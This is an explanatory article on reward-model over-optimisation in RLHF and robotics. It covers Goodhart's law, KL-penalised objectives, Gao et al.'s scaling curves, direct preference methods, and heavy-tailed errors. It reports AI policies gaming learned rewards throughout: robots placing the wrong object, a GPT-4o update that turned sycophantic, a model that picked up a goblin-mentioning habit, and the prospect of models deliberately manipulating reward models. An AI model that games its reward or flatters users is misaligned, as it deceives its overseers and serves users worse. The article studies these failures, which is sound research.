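# Reward-model over-optimisation and learned rewards that ignore outcomes

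## Learned rewards and the two ways they fail

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system being trained, called the policy, is usually a neural network that chooses the next word of a text, the next click on a screen or the next movement of a robot arm. One complete attempt, such as a finished response, a session at a computer or a robot's execution of a task, is called a rollout, and its numerical score is called the reward. A program can compute the reward exactly for some tasks, but for many others developers train a second network, the reward model, on human or automatic labels and use its scores in place of a person's judgment.

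Training maximises a learned score, called the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want, as people, tests or a simulator's internal state would measure it. In over-optimisation, the proxy keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls. Another failure is outcome insensitivity, in which the reward model gives much the same score whether or not the policy did the task, so the score cannot guide training towards doing it.

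### Why developers learn a reward at all

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the case for learning rewards with the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to write that function. People can recognise a scrambled egg even if they can't specify one in code, but they can't judge every attempt, because training may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore fitted a network to a small sample of human judgments and used it to score the rest. In Atari games and simulated robotics, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

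The same gap exists in every field where learned rewards are now common. A program can grade mathematics or a multiple-choice test but not open-ended helpfulness, so *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trains a judge to extend reinforcement learning past checkable answers. For agents that operate a computer, engineers can write a checking script for each task, but *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such scripts cover only a handful of curated tasks and cannot score recorded sessions whose live environment no longer exists. Robotics has relied on people to label episodes, or on hand-crafted reward functions that *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes as brittle and slow to tune.

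### Three kinds of learned reward

A preference model learns from comparisons. People look at two responses to the same prompt, or two short clips of a robot, and pick the better one. The model gives each response a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952, turns a pair of scores into a predicted choice:

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

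Here x is the prompt, a and b are the responses, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If a scores one point higher than b, it predicts that people choose a about 73% of the time, and if a scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The network is often a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

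The formula contains only the difference between two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions. This means that a preference model's score has no meaning on its own. The model will rank one response above the other even if both failed at the task.

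A judge is a general language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, which developers prompt or fine-tune to read a rollout and output a verdict. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common form in which a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and a rule combines the results into one number. A judge can score tasks with no checkable answer, but the whole signal then depends on how good the judge is. Computer-using agents are especially hard to judge. The record interleaves screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning, sometimes over a hundred steps, and the judge has to establish whether the machine reached the state the user asked for or the agent merely claims it did. In a pilot study by Sun and colleagues, even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checking scripts on roughly a quarter of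 desktop verdicts, though the scripts may be wrong in some of those cases.

Robot reward models are more varied. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 of them into five families by what their output measures. The distinction that matters most here is between success models, which estimate whether the robot has completed the task or will complete it, and progress models, which estimate how far along the task is. For instance, the success model in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) estimates the chance of eventual success from the history so far, and this estimate can drop when the robot drifts off course.

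Progress labels need no further annotation once a demonstration is known to have succeeded. If the demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. This treats elapsed time as achievement, which is safe only for demonstrations that succeed. Lee and colleagues trained models to predict either success or progress on three simulated manipulation tasks, then used the predictions as rewards to train policies. The learned progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's own reward, while the learned success-or-failure reward did markedly worse.

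### How a policy uses the score

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's parameters. The policy produces n rollouts for the same task, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A robot cannot undo a movement, so the robotic version chooses among candidate actions before executing any. As *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) formulates it, the reward model scores the future expected from each of K candidates, and the robot executes only the highest-scoring one.

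In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch, so each round can introduce behaviour that was absent from the reward model's training data.

Both methods move behaviour away from the starting policy, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

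KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

In this expression, π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. The sum runs over all possible responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically. If the new policy always gives a response that the old one gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (natural-logarithm units). For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a simpler formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 nats for picking the best of 4 responses and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

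Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly builds this distance into the goal of training. The policy should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, averaged over training prompts x and over responses y that the current policy produces, and the KL term is averaged over the same prompts. The number β sets the price of moving away from π₀. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. For a robot, y is a whole execution, and r can be a grade at the end or a sum of scores along the way. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect: without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting behaviour and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

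This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the score divided by β. With β at 0.5, a one-point lead multiplies a response's odds against its rival by e², about 7.4, whether the lead reflects better work or a reward-model error. If every response to a prompt has the same score, the weights cancel and the best policy is the starting policy.

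### Over-optimisation, insensitivity and optimism

In this example, a robot is told to put the red cup on the plate. The table lists six rollouts from one policy, with invented scores from three reward models.

| Rollout | True outcome | A: good reward | B: high for every rollout | C: high for one kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Sets the red cup on the plate | Success | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
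| 2. Misses once, then sets the red cup on the plate | Success | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 3. Drops the red cup on the way | Failure | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 4. Closes the gripper on empty air | Failure | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 5. Stops with the red cup above the plate | Failure | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 6. Sets the blue cup on the plate | Failure | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A policy trained on column A would learn to put the red cup on the plate. Partial credit for unfinished attempts does no harm here, since no failure scores higher than a success, and it may help a policy that rarely finishes the task.

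The policy would learn nothing about the task from the scores in column B. All six rollouts tie, so best-of-six selection becomes a random pick that succeeds one time in three, the same rate as with no reward model. This is outcome insensitivity, in which the reward fails to separate rollouts that succeed from rollouts that fail in the same situation. Real scores are rarely identical, and a later section covers how small score differences unrelated to the outcome affect training.

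Column C differs from column A in a single cell. It still ranks a success above a failure in six of the eight pairs, but best-of-six now picks the blue cup every time. Reinforcement learning would go wrong more slowly. Early on, the policy would drop fewer cups and grasp at empty air less often, and true success could well rise with the score. After that, the easiest way left to gain reward is to reach for the blue cup instead of the red one, so true success would fall while the proxy rises towards 0.95. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy past the point where the true reward stops rising or starts to fall; the next section gives the measured curve. The wrong cell in column C is a false positive, a failed rollout that the reward model scores as a success. It was there before training began, but it causes harm only when selection or training favours that kind of rollout.

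*CriticHack* (2026) reports a result very close to column C. Robot policies trained on Robometer, a published reward model that scores progress, success and preference, ended with 9.2 ± 3.8 percentage points more wrong-object failures than policies trained on the ground-truth reward. The task, layout and training algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from the reward. Of the attempts that had previously failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures across five training runs. This looks like early training on column C, where both kinds of placement increase together. It is not yet full over-optimisation, because success still rose.

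Researchers disagree about how much reward error training can tolerate. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned model, whereas *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that language-model post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. The table suggests that the amount of error may matter less than whether the policy can reproduce an error at will, since one such error is enough to put a failure at the top of the ranking.

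Both failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A score that looked sound on successful demonstrations can mislead or go flat once a policy trains on it. When the policy earns a high score without achieving the outcome its designers intended, researchers call this reward hacking. The term also covers the gaming of hand-written rewards and software tests.

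Optimism is a separate defect from insensitivity, though column B has both. A reward model is optimistic when it scores failures as successes. If every 0.90 in column B were changed to 0.05, the optimism would be gone, but the scores would guide the policy no better than before. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports insensitivity both with and without optimism in one family of released robot world models, networks that predict what would happen if the robot carried out given actions. On one suite of simulated tasks, the released model gave 79% of failing action sequences a value above 0.5. On another, it gave only 2.5% of failures a value above 0.5, but it also gave 99.7% of successes a value of 0.5 or below. The chance that a random success outscored a random failure was 0.497 on the first suite and 0.479 on the second, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

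Optimism can also occur without insensitivity. If every failure scores 0.70 and every success 0.95, best-of-n will choose a success whenever there is one, but a filter that accepts everything above 0.5 will accept every failure too. Lowering all the scores would fix that filter, but it would not help in column B, where the successes' scores would fall along with the failures'.

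## How true performance rises and then falls

To find the point where more proxy reward stops helping, researchers have to measure the true reward repeatedly during training, and people are too slow and costly for that. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model instead of people. Researchers still fit, test and revise the curves the group published in 2022.

### A reward model in place of people

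The stand-in had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its score counted as the truth by definition, so researchers call it the gold reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, producing 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues kept back a tenth of them for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

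They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and repeated part of the work with a 6-billion-parameter policy. At this stage they used the gold model only to score the results. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it ranked an answer about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly, flattens and then falls as the number of responses grows, while the proxy score keeps rising.

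### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for each method. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score. The coefficient α governs the early gain and β governs how quickly the gain gives way to loss. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the β that sets the price of KL in the training objective.)

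Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β · exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n, d follows from n alone. Rank all of the starting policy's possible responses by proxy score, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One random response is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, this gives the formula quoted in the previous section:

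KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 60,000 the result is 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10.0 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

The derivation assumes that the same response is almost never sampled twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample is a policy with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. At most, best-of-n gives the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below one. Long responses usually meet this condition, but a two-word answer to a riddle may not. On such prompts the formula overstates how far best-of-n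 has moved from the original policy, but this doesn't change the measured rise and fall of the gold score with n.

The table shows one example with invented coefficients: α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n, and α = 0.42 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.78 |
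| 10 | 3.2 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.13 |
| 148 | 12.2 | out of reach | 1.46 (peak) |
| 400 | 20.0 | out of reach | 1.21 |

The best-of-n peak corresponds to about 1,400 samples. It would take about 200 billion samples to lose the whole gain, so in practice best-of-n loses only a little of it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its peak is also harder to locate because it is more sensitive to β. If β were 10% lower, the best-of-n peak would move from 6.25 to 7.7 nats, while the reinforcement-learning peak would move from 148 to 323 nats.

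Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held in a later experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported. They chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, and it probably fails for very small distances because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

### What moves the peak

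Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A developer could therefore fit the curve on small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one, but would need gold scores to do so. During training, a developer sees the proxy's own score, for which Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula.

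More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Larger proxies did not need much less data to cross this threshold, a result that Gao and colleagues say contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up.

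Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Because only two sizes were tested, this is weak evidence that stronger policies do not exploit a reward model faster, and a 2026 experiment described below suggests that they do.

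The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, so it acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be especially sensitive to training settings. A later section covers other ways of limiting the policy.

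A given KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in reinforcement learning as in best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods' curves were much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

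All of these measurements compare a proxy with the gold model that labelled its data. They don't measure the gap between those labels and what people want. Human labellers can choose a response that only looks right, and a policy can learn to produce such responses, but in this set-up any response the gold model scores highly is good by definition. In the riddle example, picking from 30,000 responses produced an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

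The proxies also shared the gold model's GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not transfer to human judgment. Errors that both models share would make the proxy look better than it is. The experiments can therefore show that a downturn happens and how it depends on size and data, but the KL values at which it happened can't be used to predict when people would notice one.

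### The same hump without a separate reward model

Many developers now train the policy without a separate reward model. The exact solution in the previous section expresses the best policy in terms of the reward, and rearranging it gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x), where β is again the weight on the KL penalty. The last term is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with β log(π/π₀) as an implicit reward. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use different loss functions.

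In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall, even though these methods give the policy no separate score to maximise. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using all three methods and seven values of β. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, performance first improved and then declined. When the constraint on KL was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

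The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. This is consistent with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because in these methods the policy is also the reward model, so increasing its size enlarges both.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, has the same shape as their best-of-n curve and fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which of these two formulas describes it better.

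### Retraining, more data and newer models

Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, and the curve's coefficients stay the same. The final gold score should then be βd log k higher than if the policy had covered the same distance with one reward model.

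In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Retraining prevented the collapse. The best recipe pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each time. Gains still flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

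The recipe in which each round continues from the last round's policy is the closest to the prediction's assumptions, but it did worst. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The prediction assumes short stages, but Wolf and colleagues ran each round long enough to over-optimise, so later rounds started from a damaged policy. The lesson for developers is to stop each round early or to restart.

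The effect of data, which Gao and colleagues could not reduce to a clean formula, is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The square root of a logarithm comes from a standard fact about selection: the largest of M normal draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log M) standard deviations. Comparisons can guide the choice only among responses they have something to say about, so once K passes roughly log M, moving further brings no reliable gain. Doubling the useful KL budget then means squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 600 to 360,000.

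To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, and the square root fit was statistically significantly better only for the larger proxies. The law describes the height of the peak but not the fall afterwards, and the experiments involved selecting or reweighting existing responses, without training a policy.

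In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a more complicated pattern during training. Their proxies were judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compared two short stories and gave a verdict, either directly or after written reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as gold, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on the verdicts of a reasoning judge of the same size rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501.

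In their runs, policy size did matter. Under a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence rather than training step, so the two results are not directly comparable, but larger policies may still need to stop training earlier. Under judges that answered directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. Direct judges also produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, even though the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

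Loosening the KL constraint did no harm over the range tested. Under a direct judge, the peak gold rating rose from 357 with the tightest constraint to 1,122 with the loosest. Stopping too early can evidently hurt performance more than over-optimisation does.

The same experiments give a reason to distrust high ratings from a gold model. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint of a policy trained under a direct judge opened with the same line. When a different, larger judge compared the two groups' best stories, it chose those from policies trained under direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

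### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly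 off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the update based on the user results.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* presents this as a case of over-optimisation, a term that OpenAI's account does not use. The label fits in that training raised a measured reward while the behaviour OpenAI wanted got worse. But OpenAI published no curve of reward against quality, and it changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The case also involves a gap between people's ratings and the quality of the answers, which experiments with a synthetic gold reward leave out. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly can still make a model sycophantic.

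*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a milder case that lasted longer. OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored responses that mentioned the creatures higher than responses to the same problem that didn't. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without that prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was found, and it picked up the habit too.

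## Why optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A rollout can earn a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Selection and training favour both kinds of rollout, so they favour the reward model's errors as well as quality. The policy may only be worse than its score suggests, or it may get worse as its score rises. Which happens depends largely on how the errors relate to true value.

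### Selecting on noise

Suppose a response's proxy score is X + Z, where X is its true value and Z is an error that has nothing to do with X. If both follow normal distributions, a response with proxy score c has the expected true value

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The formula holds because X and X + Z are jointly normal, which makes the expected value of X a linear function of the score, with slope Cov(X, X + Z)/Var(X + Z). Since X and Z are independent, this slope equals Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately when the error isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds.

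For example, let true value have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the error one of 0.6, both with mean zero. The variances are 0.64 and 0.36, so the slope is 0.64. Best-of-n selection then gives these averages:

| Responses sampled | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.07 | 1.17 |

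The winner's true value is always lower than its score, and the gap widens as n grows. But the true value keeps rising, because the slope of true value against score is a ratio of variances and can't be negative. A noisier reward model only makes the slope shallower. Noise of this kind therefore wouldn't make the true value fall. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall, so they concluded that their proxies must have had errors of some other kind.

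"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects these two kinds of error to the two coefficients of its curves. Independent noise reduces the early gain, which α measures, while β mostly reflects errors that appear as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. On this reading, the retraining analysed in the paper can reduce only the loss that β measures, and the loss from independent noise remains.

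### Errors that depend on true value

True value is the proxy score minus the error, so it falls only if the error grows faster than the score. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen mainly outside the training data. Suppose people compared answers of 100 to 400 words and the longer answer was usually more informative, so the reward model learned to add a point for every extra 100 words. Padding a 400-word answer to 1,000 words then earns six more points but makes the answer worse. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

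In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao et al. did not expect their policies to manipulate the reward model on purpose, because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do so. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once stronger models could.

A correlation between error and true value isn't enough to produce a rise and fall. If the two are jointly normal with covariance Cov(X, Z), the slope becomes

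(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2·Cov(X, Z))

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that more selection still increases true value whenever true value varies more than the error. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with true value, selection can reduce true value, but it does so from the start rather than after an initial gain, because the relationship is linear.

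The relation has to change along the way, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a simple case. True value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but on ordinary ones, with true values between −1 and 1, it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of true value, so the model is unbiased. Among responses that score above 0, the average true value is 0.56. It rises to 0.74 for responses that score above 1, then drops to 0.34 for those above 3. Only about one response in 740 is good enough to deserve a score above 3, while about one in 20 is an ordinary response that gets there by a lucky error. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit under ever stricter selection as zero. It is in fact 1, the upper edge of the unreliable band, but the fall in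 between is real.)

### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also cause a downturn if a few of them are extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(score > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every t > 0. Power laws and lognormal distributions have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

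A selection rule might accept only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of accepted responses returns to the average before selection as the threshold rises. This happens because, although a moderately high score is some evidence of quality, an extremely high score almost certainly comes from a single very large error, which is unrelated to quality.

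Their main theorem concerns the KL penalty. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any target, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds the target and whose divergence from the original is within the limit. The result also applies to policies if each action has a fixed consequence and the reward depends only on the finished rollout, as when a language model writes text. It doesn't require error and true value to be independent.

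The proof moves a little probability a long way. Raise the chance of a score above t to c/t, and the mean goes up by at least about c. The cost in KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy's does so with probability c/t, where c = 10. When t is 1,000, the new policy exceeds it one time in 100, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15 nats. When t is a million, the new policy exceeds it one time in 100,000, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats for at least the same gain in average reward. If the starting policy instead exceeded t with probability e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was.

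When true value is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also score highly, and that the outcome depends on how training unfolds.

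The two open reward models they tested, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion, don't seem to have this problem. Starling's scores were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but the evidence from random strings of tokens was less clear. They also searched for strings that Starling overrates. A policy that used the best of these one time in a hundred would gain about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. They infer from the scores that the errors are probably light-tailed too, but they didn't measure the errors directly, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

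A score confined to a fixed range, such as a success probability or a rubric grade, cannot have a heavy tail. This rules out unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence, but it leaves false positives at the top of the range. Clipping a score can also introduce an error, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a trading agent that would no longer avoid very large losses. Another option is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that limiting Rényi divergence, which penalises making rare responses common more heavily than KL divergence does, keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy tails.

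If the tails are light, the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on a response's true value, so that the responses the reward model overrates tend to be bad. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### The exponential tilt

The KL-penalised objective from the opening section, E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), has a solution that predicts which kinds of rollout become more common. For a single task, with M as the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's rollouts, that solution is

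π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / M

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log M. Putting this into the objective leaves

β · log M − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Researchers call this reweighting an exponential tilt.

Now sort the rollouts into classes, such as correct answers and wrong ones. If a class starts with share p, its share after the tilt is p · M_c/M, where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) within the class. When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share is then roughly

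p · [1 + (mean score of the class − mean score of all rollouts)/β]

Under weak optimisation, a class of answers becomes more common exactly when its mean score exceeds the overall mean, even if it scores lower than the correct answers. When β is small, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so the class that fills the top of the score range comes to dominate the output, whatever its mean score.

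In this invented example, a policy answers factual questions. At the start, 30% of its answers are correct, and all score 0.7. Another 60% are muddled and score 0.2. The remaining 10% are fluent but false. Half of those score 0.3, because the reward model detects the error, and half score 1.0. The fluent false answers average 0.65, which is less than the correct ones but well above the overall mean of 0.395.

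| β | Correct | Fluent but false | Muddled | Mean proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 54% | 32% | 15% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 77% | under 1% | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 99% | under 1% | 1.00 |

As with the blue cup in the opening section, false answers first become more common alongside correct ones and then replace them. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see it rise from 30% to 54% and might not notice that false answers had tripled. *CriticHack* describes the same two regimes in robot policies, and a later section covers its tests of the prediction.

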